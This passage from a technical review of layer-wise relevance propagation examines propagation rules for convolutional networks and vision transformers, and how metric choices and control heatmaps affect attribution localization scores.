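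Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, and normalisation then multiplies their sum by −1 and adds 3, giving −2 + 3 = 1. If LRP passes relevance unchanged through the normalisation, the αβ rule with β = 0 assigns all of it to the first input. Merging the normalisation into the preceding layer gives the same output, with contributions of −3 and 1 and a bias of 3, but the rule then assigns all the relevance to the second input. The merged layer gives the sensible attribution, because the first input lowers the final value.

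Canonization fixes this by merging the normalisation into a neighbouring layer before running LRP. If the normalisation follows a convolution with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has weights aw / √(v + δ) and bias a(b − m) / √(v + δ) + c. Pahde and colleagues apply this to VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. DenseNet needs an extra step because a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. They move the ReLU ahead of the normalisation, changing its threshold from zero to the value that the normalisation would map to zero, and then merge the normalisation into the convolution.

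They tested two composites on 50 ImageNet classes. Both use the ε rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutions, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 2. They measured localization with relevance mass accuracy, the share of all relevance that lies in the object's box, which is close to attribution localization. On VGG-16, merging raised the score from 0.64 to 0.71 for the α = 1 composite and from 0.65 to 0.77 for the α = 2 composite. On EfficientNet-B0, however, merging lowered the α = 2 composite's score from 0.79 to 0.73.

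Merging changed two measures of faithfulness in opposite directions on VGG-16. Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed relevance of random sets of pixels with the change in the output after replacing those pixels. Merging lowered it from 0.09 to 0.08 for the α = 1 composite and from 0.05 to 0.03 for the α = 2 composite. The other measure replaces pixels in order of relevance and is higher when the output falls faster. Merging raised it from 0.36 to 0.39 for α = 1 and from 0.38 to 0.39 for α = 2. The clearest argument for merging is that it removes an arbitrary dependence on how the network is written.

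### Residual connections

ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network, consists of blocks that add their input to the output of their convolutions. A skip connection carries the input past the convolutions. At each addition, LRP has to divide the relevance between the skip connection and the convolutions.

The basic rule can handle an addition. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the convolutions −2, for a sum of 1, the two paths receive 3 and −2 times the relevance of the sum. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, instead split relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, so the paths receive 3/5 and 2/5. This conserves the total and avoids large relevances of opposite sign. But it gives positive relevance to a path that lowered the sum, the same fault as in the single-layer counterexample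 by Bach and colleagues (2015).

Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the insertion-deletion score. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, and deletion removes them from the photograph in the same order. The score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion. Their method scored 54.5%, compared with 1.1% for their LRP baseline and 37.1% for Grad-CAM, which weights the maps in the last convolutional layer by their gradients.

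Much of this lead may come from a different step, rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels. In a version that sent no relevance through unmodified skip connections, rounding alone raised the score from 37.6% to 51.0%. Splitting relevance according to size rather than equally added only 2.8 points.

### AttnLRP and the parts of a transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers let tokens exchange information. From each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by every token's key gives scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

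The rules for convolutional networks assume that the weights are fixed and only the unit values depend on the image. In attention, the weights depend on the image too. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each operation with a linear approximation at the current input. A bias term absorbs the relevance of any remainder that belongs to no input.

1. **The weighted sum.** Each product of a weight and a value receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, as under the basic rule. Half goes to the weight and half to the value. Gradient times input would give both of them the full amount and so double the total.
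2. **Softmax.** Let sᵢ be a score, aᵢ the weight that softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ the relevance that has arrived at this weight. The linear approximation gives the score the relevance sᵢ(Rᵢ − aᵢ Σₖ Rₖ).
3. **The scores.** Each score is a sum of products of query and key numbers, so relevance again goes half to the queries and half to the keys.
4. **The tokens.** Queries, keys and values are ordinary linear functions of the tokens, and the ε or γ rule passes their relevance on.

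The softmax step can lose most of the relevance. For example, softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If these weights have relevances of 2 and 1, the scores receive −0.19 and 0, so the total falls from 3 to −0.19. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to −0.39 and 0.19.

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply to each token, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of the token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling those numbers leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to zero and all the relevance vanishes. AttnLRP avoids this by passing relevance through the layer unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the same treatment for activation functions and notes that early transformer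 versions of LRP skipped the fully connected blocks between attention layers.

An older alternative treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. *HiLRP* compares this constant-weight rule with the softmax rule in an ablation, where the constant-weight rule keeps 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax rule keeps 0.29. The softmax rule still localizes better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. The constant-weight rule's heatmap also shows only which patches supplied the information, not why the network attended to them.

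### Relevance for position

Attention alone does not register a patch's position, so many vision transformers add a position vector, P, to the patch's content vector, E. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods discard the relevance that belongs to P. Their method uses the ε rule to divide the relevance R of each entry in the sum, so the position receives P · R / (P + E + ε). If E is 3, P is 1 and R is 4, the position receives almost 1. The method then adds the positive relevance of the position to that of the content at each patch.

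They compared this with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. To test localization, they turned each heatmap into a black-and-white mask and calculated its mean intersection over union with the annotated object mask. This is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over images. It rose from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest model, from 50.0% to 51.7% for the middle one, and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest.

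Bakish and colleagues' method had mixed faithfulness results against AttnLRP. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the models kept more of their accuracy with the new method, by 4.0 points on average for the predicted class. Masking the most relevant pixels first should make accuracy fall faster under a better method, but theirs did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

The localization gains may arise because the classifier uses position, for example to relate the parts of an object that spans several patches. But objects in ImageNet tend to be central, so relevance assigned to position could also improve localization scores by favoring the center of the image. Comparing the method only with AttnLRP cannot separate these explanations.

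### HiLRP and networks that merge patches

Many newer vision transformers progressively merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows. *HiLRP* handles these models by sorting their operations into four types. It applies the γ rule to linear maps, including patch merging. In a product of two quantities that both depend on the image, it holds one constant. In normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant. When tokens are rearranged, their relevance moves with them.

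The experiments used public models without further training, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The main localization measure was the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object. The results below are for 100 images per model. A relevance sum of 1 means that the pixel relevances add up to the logit.

| Network | AttnLRP: Pointing Game | AttnLRP: relevance sum | HiLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: relevance sum |
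|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

AttnLRP has no rules for merging patches, and its relevance sums are far from 1 on all five networks. It still scores between 0.80 and 0.98 for localization, so a good localization score doesn't show that a heatmap's relevance adds up to the logit. HiLRP's sums are closer to 1 but still far from exact at the pixels. On the plain ViT-B, HiLRP scores lower than AttnLRP, at 0.70 against 0.78.

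*HiLRP* rejects faithfulness correlation as a measure of faithfulness because the metric's averages ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 across all models and methods, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23. This comparison somewhat overstates the noise, because averaging over 100 images reduces the uncertainty to about 0.02, but such weak correlations are still a poor basis for ranking methods.

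The preferred measure is agreement with Shapley values, which average the change in the logit when an image segment is added to different combinations of other segments. On 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's was 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08, and only the difference on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly larger than the uncertainty.

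### Selecting rules by a score

Every method above leaves settings to the user. HiLRP uses γ = 0.25 nearly everywhere, and its localization depends on that value for every network. If an analyst tries many settings and keeps the one that puts the most relevance on the object, a high localization score results from the search and is no longer independent evidence that the heatmap shows what the classifier uses.

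*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures how far localization and faithfulness diverge. The study adds a temperature setting to the αβ rule. A temperature of 1 leaves the rule unchanged, and lower temperatures concentrate relevance on the largest contributions. The researchers tried 2,021 configurations across all methods on 50 ImageNet-S images. For each method, they selected one configuration by localization and another by faithfulness, then tested both on 565 other images.

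The next table gives results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. All configurations except the unchanged αβ rule were selected by localization. Pixel flipping replaces the most relevant pixels first and records the class score over the first 20% of replacements, so a lower number means a more faithful heatmap.

| Method | Attribution localization | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
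| αβ rule, unchanged | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| αβ rule, tuned version | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |

Tuning raised the αβ rule's localization by 0.2 but made its heatmaps less faithful. Selecting the settings by faithfulness instead improved pixel flipping to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The tuned version also had the best localization on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but ordinary LRP rules had the best pixel-flipping results. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharper heatmaps can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the mask.

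Testing on new images does not solve this problem, because a preference for relevance on objects can carry over from one collection of object photographs to another whether or not it reflects the classifier. The tuned settings did keep their lead in localization on PASCAL VOC without further adjustment, so they were not merely fitted to the 50 ImageNet-S images.

The results of Pahde and colleagues show a similar conflict between ordinary composites. On VGG-16 with merged normalisation, the α = 2 composite scores higher on relevance mass accuracy, 0.77 to 0.71, but the α = 1 composite scores higher on faithfulness correlation, 0.08 to 0.03. Both score 0.39 on the faithfulness measure that replaces pixels in order of relevance. The localization measures also disagree with each other, since the α = 1 composite scores higher on relevance rank accuracy, 0.71 to 0.67. Relevance rank accuracy is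 the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels the mask covers.

Vukadin and colleagues propose combining faithfulness, robustness and localization in a single score. This makes it easier to choose a composite, but the score still favors composites that mark the object. An analyst who wants to use localization as evidence would do better to choose the composite by a faithfulness test alone, then compute the localization score on other images. The choice of faithfulness test needs its own justification, since these tests can also give conflicting results.

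Even the standard composite has this problem to some extent. Practitioners chose its rules by looking at heatmaps, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues remark that its results match an "intuitive expectation" of where relevance should go. Most people expect the relevance in a photograph of a cow to fall on the cow, so choosing rules by eye probably favoured high localization scores before anyone calculated them.

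## Computing the attribution localization score

The attribution localization score is simple to compute, but an analyst first has to make several choices, such as which class to explain and how to treat negative relevance. These choices can change the score, as can the propagation rules.

### The formula and its predecessor

Kohlbrenner and colleagues define the score and its size-weighted version as

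μ = Rᵢₙ / Rₜₒₜ and μw = μ · Sₜₒₜ / Sᵢₙ

Rᵢₙ is the sum of the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, and Rₜₒₜ is the sum of the positive relevance in the whole image. Sᵢₙ is the number of pixels in the box, and Sₜₒₜ is the number of pixels in the image.

Suppose a 10 × 10 pixel image has a 25-pixel mask, and the positive relevance adds up to 6 inside the mask and 4 outside it. Then μ is 6/10 = 0.6. A uniform heatmap would score 0.25, because the mask covers a quarter of the image. Dividing 0.6 by 0.25 gives μw = 2.4, so the mask holds 2.4 times as much relevance as it would in a uniform heatmap.

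The score comes from the outside-inside ratio, which *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) introduced. This ratio is the mean relevance per pixel outside the box divided by the mean relevance per pixel inside it. In the example, these means are 4/75 and 6/25, so the ratio is 0.22. A uniform heatmap has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means more relevance on the object.

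Lapuschkin and colleagues trusted LRP and used the 2016 ratio to measure how much two kinds of classifier rely on context. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead used μ to evaluate LRP, trusting their classifiers.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues changed the formula to avoid numerical problems with some box sizes. If the box fills the image, for example, there are no outside pixels to average, but μ is 1. Otherwise, for a single heatmap without negative relevance, either score can be calculated from the other and the mask size. If the mask covers a fraction a of the image, the outside-inside ratio equals a(1 − μ) / ((1 − a)μ).

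An average of μw over many images gives small objects much more weight, because the highest possible μw is 20 for a mask that covers 5% of the image and 2 for one that covers half.

| | μ, small mask | μ, large mask | Average μ | Average μw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 3.6 |

Method A has the higher average μ, but method B has the higher average μw. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report both averages. They also report the average μ for two subsets of objects, those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image and those whose boxes cover at most half.

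### What happens to negative relevance

Both sums in μ leave out negative relevance, which keeps the score a share between 0 and 1. The next table adds one pixel with a relevance of −5 to the 100-pixel example, either outside or inside the mask.

| Treatment of negative relevance | −5 outside the mask | −5 inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out (μ) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keep the sign | 1.2 | 0.2 |
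| Take absolute values | 0.4 | 0.73 |

The 2016 formula keeps the sign, although the accompanying text describes the ratio as a measure of positive relevance.

Leaving out negative relevance also discards information. For the second class of the two-input network, a composite of the basic and αβ rules gave the inputs relevances of 3 and −1, while the αβ rule in both layers gave them 2 and 0. If x₁ is the object, μ is 1 in both cases, even though only the composite's relevances show evidence against the class.

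μ also doesn't measure how much positive and negative relevance cancel. Suppose one heatmap has a positive total of 13 and a negative total of −3, and another has totals of 113 and −103. Both sum to a logit of 10, and they get the same μ if the same share of their positive relevance is on the object. A high μ therefore doesn't mean that an equally high share of the logit comes from the object.

The score μ is undefined (0/0) when every relevance is negative, which can happen under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 if the logit is negative. Negative logits can arise in practice because Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain the true class even when the classifier predicts another.

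### Different scores for one classifier

The first class of the two-input network shows how much the score depends on the propagation rule. Its output is 3 for the input (1, 2). If x₁ is the object and x₂ is the context, a uniform heatmap scores 0.5.

| Rule | Relevances of x₁ and x₂ | μ |
|---|---|---|
| basic | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 2/3 and 7/3 | 0.22 |
| αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.33 |
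| flat, in the lower layer | 3/2 and 3/2 | 0.5 |
| box, in the lower layer | 5/3 and 4/3 | 0.56 |

For the γ rule, μ equals 2γ / (3 + 6γ), so an analyst can obtain any score between 0 and 0.33 by adjusting γ. If x₂ is the object instead, each score becomes one minus the score in the table, and the ranking of the rules reverses.

Setting x₁ to zero raises the output from 3 to 4, so by this test the object is evidence against the class. Every rule in the table except the basic rule still gives it positive relevance, so the higher scores for x₁ are not more accurate.

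### Outliers and scores based on rank

Because μ adds up relevance, a single extreme pixel can determine the result. If one pixel inside the mask of the 100-pixel image gains a relevance of 40, μ rises from 0.6 to 46/50 = 0.92. If a pixel outside the mask gains it instead, μ falls to 6/50 = 0.12.

*Restricting the Flow*, which introduced an attribution method that adds noise inside the network, describes this problem in real heatmaps. When the researchers divided the relevance inside the box by the total relevance, plain gradients scored best on ResNet-50 because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. So they switched to relevance rank accuracy, which depends only on how the pixels rank by relevance.

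*Restricting the Flow* applies the rank score to 11,849 ImageNet images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture. On ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.259, lower than every other method except random relevance (0.167). SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, scored 0.439. Plain gradients do not always have an advantage under the summed score. They had the lowest summed score, 0.411, in the main ViT-B/16 comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, though that study used a different network, outlines instead of boxes, and the absolute values of the gradients.

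*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for four related scores: the pointing game, relevance mass accuracy, relevance rank accuracy and top-k intersection. The table below compares these with the scores already defined and with the energy-based pointing game. In the formulas, R⁺ is the positive part of a pixel's relevance, m is the number of pixels in the mask, and T(k) is how many of the k most relevant pixels lie inside the mask.

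The rank-based scores require each pixel's relevance. Suppose 15 pixels inside the mask have a relevance of 0.4, 20 pixels outside it have 0.2, and all others have zero. In the last two columns, one of the zero-relevance pixels has a relevance of 40 instead.

| Score | Formula | Original heatmap | Outlier inside | Outlier outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution localization, μ | Σᵢₙ R⁺ / Σ R⁺ | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
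| Size-weighted localization, μw | μ · Sₜₒₜ / m | 2.40 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| Outside-inside ratio (lower is better) | (Σₒᵤₜ R / (Sₜₒₜ − m)) / (Σᵢₙ R / m) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Σᵢₙ R / Σ R | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Energy-based pointing game | Σᵢₙ R / Σ R, usually without negative values | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | T(m) / m | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Top-k intersection, k = 10 | T(k) / k | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
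| Pointing game | T(1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Relevance mass accuracy, as Hedström and colleagues write it, includes negative relevance with its sign. It equals μ when a heatmap has no negative relevance, but can otherwise exceed 1 or fall below 0. The energy-based pointing game is a ratio of sums despite its name, and it equals μ when the analyst removes negative values first.

The other three scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains, so a perfect ranking scores 1 for every object. Top-k intersection takes the same number of pixels, k, for every image. *Playing the Network Backward* sets k to 1,000, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so a 500-pixel object cannot score above 0.5. For a large object, the same k tests only the strongest peaks of the heatmap.

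Because rank accuracy ignores the amounts of relevance, it can stay the same when more relevance falls outside the mask. If the 20 pixels outside the mask had a relevance of 0.39 instead of 0.2, μ would fall from 0.6 to 0.43, but rank accuracy would stay at 0.6. Rank accuracy can also become arbitrary for a sparse heatmap. If fewer than m pixels have any relevance, the top m includes pixels tied at zero, and the software's sorting order determines which of them count.

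The pointing game scores each image 0 or 1 based on one pixel, so researchers average the scores over many images. An outlier inside the mask doesn't change the score if the heatmap already peaks there, but one outside the mask turns a hit into a miss.

### Ties and coarse heatmaps

The pointing game needs a rule for heatmaps in which several pixels share the highest relevance. Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring heatmaps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask. A completely uniform heatmap therefore scores a perfect 1, because all its pixels are tied. The toolkit of MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, instead uses only the first maximum it finds. In a uniform heatmap this is the top left pixel, so the same heatmap would nearly always miss.

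*Playing the Network Backward* measures how much ties affect the pointing game on 565 ImageNet-S images. KernelSHAP, one of the methods it compares, divides each image into about 80 patches and assigns each a single relevance, so about a thousand pixels typically tie for the highest relevance. TIBAV, another method, assigns relevance to the vision transformer's 16 × 16-pixel patches. An LRP heatmap usually has a single highest pixel. The researchers recalculated the pointing game in two ways, by drawing one of the tied pixels at random and by averaging every heatmap over 16 × 16-pixel cells. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16.

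| Method | Median number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel | One random tied pixel | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| γ rule | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |

KernelSHAP leads by almost 0.09 when any tied pixel counts, but the γ rule scores higher in both of the other columns. Averaging raises the LRP scores because a stray pixel outside the object barely changes the mean of 256 pixels. The effect is larger on VGG-16, where averaging raises the γ rule's score from 0.692 to 0.908. A comparison between a coarse method and a fine one can therefore reflect their resolution more than the regions they highlight.

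Ties do not affect μ, because μ counts each tied pixel in proportion to its relevance. KernelSHAP's μ on ViT-B/16 is 0.565, lower than the γ rule's 0.644. Resolution can still affect μ at the edge of the object, as it does with the flat rule.

### Preparing the mask

Replacing a box with an outline inside it cannot raise μ, but it can raise μw. If the object fills only 15 of the 25 pixels in the example's box and has 4.5 of the 6 units of relevance there, μ falls from 0.6 to 0.45, while μw rises from 2.4 to 0.45/0.15 = 3. Box scores and outline scores are therefore not comparable, even for identical heatmaps.

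The mask can also cover only part of an object. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) apply the formula for μ to heatmaps for concepts such as "wheel", using masks that mark only the matching regions.

If an image contains several objects of the explained class, the mask should normally include all of them. Suppose the mask in the example covers only one cow, and half the relevance outside it lies on a second cow. Then μ is 0.6, even though the second cow is equally good evidence for "cow". Including both cows in the mask raises μ to 0.8.

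Kohlbrenner and colleagues score each class separately, so a photograph with three classes counts three times in the average. They point out that images with many small boxes therefore influence the result more than images with one large object.

Most classifiers also need a square input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues rescale VOC photographs to a square, since cropping could cut off objects away from the center. For ImageNet, they crop the longer side to leave a central square and adjust the boxes to match. Rescaling distorts the object but preserves its share of the image, whereas cropping can change that share. If a cow covers a quarter of a 4:3 photograph and lies entirely within the central square, cropping increases its share to a third. A uniform heatmap then scores 0.33 instead of 0.25.

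Cropping can also remove an object completely. *Playing the Network Backward* excludes one test image because its mask lies entirely outside the crop.

### Preparing the heatmap

LRP explains one class at a time, so the analyst has to choose between the true class and the predicted one. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the true class, while Hedström and colleagues use the predicted class. The choice matters only when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a cow for a horse, using the true class explains a "cow" logit that did not determine the answer, while using the predicted class compares a heatmap for "horse" with a mask of a cow.

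A high μ does not mean that the classifier recognised the object correctly. *Playing the Network Backward* explains the true class and includes an image of a kuvasz, a white breed of dog, that the classifier took for an English setter. The evidence for both breeds could well lie on the dog, so explaining either one could give a high μ.

In a colour image, LRP assigns separate relevances to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so the analyst has to combine them before computing the score. Suppose a pixel outside the mask in the 100-pixel example, which previously had no relevance, now has the relevances 3, −2 and 0.

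| Way of combining the channels | Relevance of the pixel | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the values | 1 | 0.55 |
| Remove negative values, then add | 3 | 0.46 |
| Add the absolute values | 5 | 0.40 |

Tutorial code from Quantus adds the three channel values, which preserves the heatmap's total. For plain gradients, *Playing the Network Backward* takes the largest absolute value instead, which would be 3 for this pixel.

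### How Quantus computes μ

Published descriptions of μ in Quantus differ. Motzkus and colleagues describe the toolkit's score as the positive relevance inside the mask divided by all positive relevance, which is how Kohlbrenner and colleagues define μ. *Playing the Network Backward*, which computed all its scores with Quantus, gives a formula that first takes the absolute value of every relevance value and divides each by the largest. The formula also adds 0.000000001 to the denominator.

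Two of these steps are harmless. Dividing every relevance by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, and the small constant prevents division by zero and matters only when the heatmap is practically zero everywhere.

Taking absolute values, however, counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. In the 100-pixel example with a relevance of −5 inside the mask, this raises the score from 0.6 to 0.73. For the second class of the two-input network, the composite gave x₁ and x₂ relevances of 3 and −1. If x₂ is the object, μ is 0 without absolute values and 0.25 with them. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* shows a warning that taking absolute values or normalising may destroy or skew the information in a heatmap.

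The two descriptions may reflect different settings, since *Playing the Network Backward* presents absolute values and normalisation as options the user can switch on. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by setting negative relevances to zero before passing the heatmap to Quantus, because both formulas then give the μ of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. The localization scores from *Playing the Network Backward* in this section and the previous one use absolute values and outlines, so they are not directly comparable with the scores Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed from positive relevance and boxes.

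## Comparing the score with heatmaps that ignore the classifier

A localization score of 0.7 is hard to interpret unless we know what a control, a heatmap unrelated to the classifier, would score on the same images. The simplest control spreads relevance evenly over the image, and others place it in the middle or along edges. Since a control does not depend on the trained classifier, any score it gets above zero comes from the object prior.

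### The first large comparison

Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored LRP on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 and tested on the VOC 2007 photographs, and on VGG-16, tested on the ImageNet validation images. They compared composites with LRP that used one rule in every layer, and added two methods from outside LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Pattern attribution, which they ran only on ImageNet, adjusts the network's weights with patterns estimated from data. Their only control was a uniform map.

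In the table, "small" means boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, and "flat" means the composite uses the flat rule in the first layer.

| Method | VOC: μw | VOC: μ, small | VOC: μ | ImageNet: μw | ImageNet: μ, small | ImageNet: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat | 2.716 | 0.307 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.276 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
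| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.306 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat | 2.598 | 0.301 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.205 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.332 | 0.706 |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.163 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.128 | 0.236 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.212 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
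| Pattern attribution | – | – | – | 1.591 | 0.303 | 0.698 |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

This table corrects one label from the published ImageNet results, which list the αβ rule applied throughout with α = 2 twice and omit the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule. The row with a μw of 1.797 probably belongs to the composite, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform the other methods. If the two labels were swapped, the αβ rule alone would beat three of the four composites on μw.

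The VOC results support their conclusion because every composite beats every other method on all three scores. On ImageNet, the composites lead on μw and on small objects but not on μ, where every method except the basic rule scores between 0.690 and 0.714. Guided backpropagation reaches 0.710, higher than three of the four composites, although its heatmaps for the Bernese mountain dog and the tiger cat look much the same. This weakness hardly lowers its score on ImageNet, because annotators marked only one class per image.

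The basic rule beats the αβ rule on VOC but comes last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's drop to the greater depth of VGG-16, and the αβ rule's poor results on VOC to photographs that show several classes. Both explanations are plausible, but the network and the dataset changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Object size

A uniform map's μ is the share of the image that the mask covers. On ImageNet this averages 0.128 for the small boxes, 0.260 for boxes that cover at most half the image, and 0.547 for all boxes. The best composite's scores also rise, from 0.397 to 0.534 and 0.714. The uniform map's averages imply that at least 38% of the ImageNet boxes cover more than half the image, because with fewer large boxes the overall average could not reach 0.547 even if each of them filled the image. The same calculation gives a minimum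 of 16% for VOC.

To allow for size, an analyst can calculate how much of the possible improvement over the control a method achieves:

(score − control) / (1 − control)

Applying this to the average μ gives 0.32 for the best composite on VOC and 0.37 on ImageNet. Most of the difference between the raw scores of 0.539 and 0.714 is therefore due to ImageNet's larger objects, not better heatmaps. Guided backpropagation scores 0.36 on ImageNet.

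The size-weighted score μw makes a similar correction for each image, so a uniform map always scores 1. It does not correct for position. Suppose a control puts all its relevance on the central 4 pixels of a 10 × 10 image. If a 16-pixel object covers those pixels, μ is 1 and μw is 6.25, the highest possible value for an object of that size. If the object is in a corner, both scores are 0. In a dataset where four out of five such objects are central and the rest are in corners, this control averages a μw of 5 without using any information about the classifier. μw also does not correct for texture, so a control that follows edges gets a higher score if objects have more detail than their surroundings.

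The size of a box also limits where it can be. A box that covers more than half the image must be more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the image, so it always contains the centre. A heatmap that peaks exactly in the middle therefore hits at least 38% of the ImageNet boxes in the pointing game.

Comparing a heatmap with several controls can rule out different parts of the object prior as the source of its score.

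| Control | Part of the object prior it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Uniform map | size |
| Random point | size, for scores that depend on the highest pixel |
| Centred blob or disc | size and central position |
| Random disc of equal area | size, and the advantage of a compact region |
| Edge map | contours and texture |
| Untrained network | texture, as the network's architecture responds to it |

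### A random point in the 2026 benchmark

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest pixel, so the equivalent of a uniform map is a random point. A random point's expected score is the average share of the image that the masks cover. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used this control when comparing 13 attribution methods on eight networks, from the convolutional ResNet-50 to several kinds of vision transformer. They explained the predicted class for 1,000 ImageNet-S images and drew the smallest box around each image's mask. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time.

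The masks cover 18% of the image, less than a third of the box area, so most of a typical box is context. This may be partly because a single box surrounds the whole mask, even when the mask consists of separate objects. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of relevance inside the outline, using absolute values. The table shows some of their results. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

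| Method and network | Pointing game, box | Share of relevance inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| VarGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Plain gradients, ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP, ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | not reported |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B because its peak always falls inside the box, even though about half of its relevance lies outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2 it scores 0.55, which is worse than a random point. AttnLRP, the only version of LRP in the benchmark, came fourth of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. Its score of 0.83 is 56% of the way from a random point's score to a perfect one.

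Nishankar and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to large, central boxes, which any compact, centre-weighted heatmap would hit. That explanation is plausible, but a random point tests only the effect of box size, so testing the effect of position would require a control point at the image centre.

The methods' rankings in the pointing game also differed between networks in the benchmark. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. A method that clearly beats the control on ResNet-50 may therefore not beat it on a transformer.

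### Central position

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compared AttnLRP with two discs, one in the middle of the image and one at a random position. Their own method explains a vision transformer's decision by dividing the image into recurring parts. To compare it with heatmaps, they kept only each heatmap's highest-valued pixels, up to the area their method had selected on the same image, which was about a quarter of the picture. They gave the discs the same area and measured how much of each region lay inside the object's box. This share equals μ for a map that is one inside the region and zero outside it.

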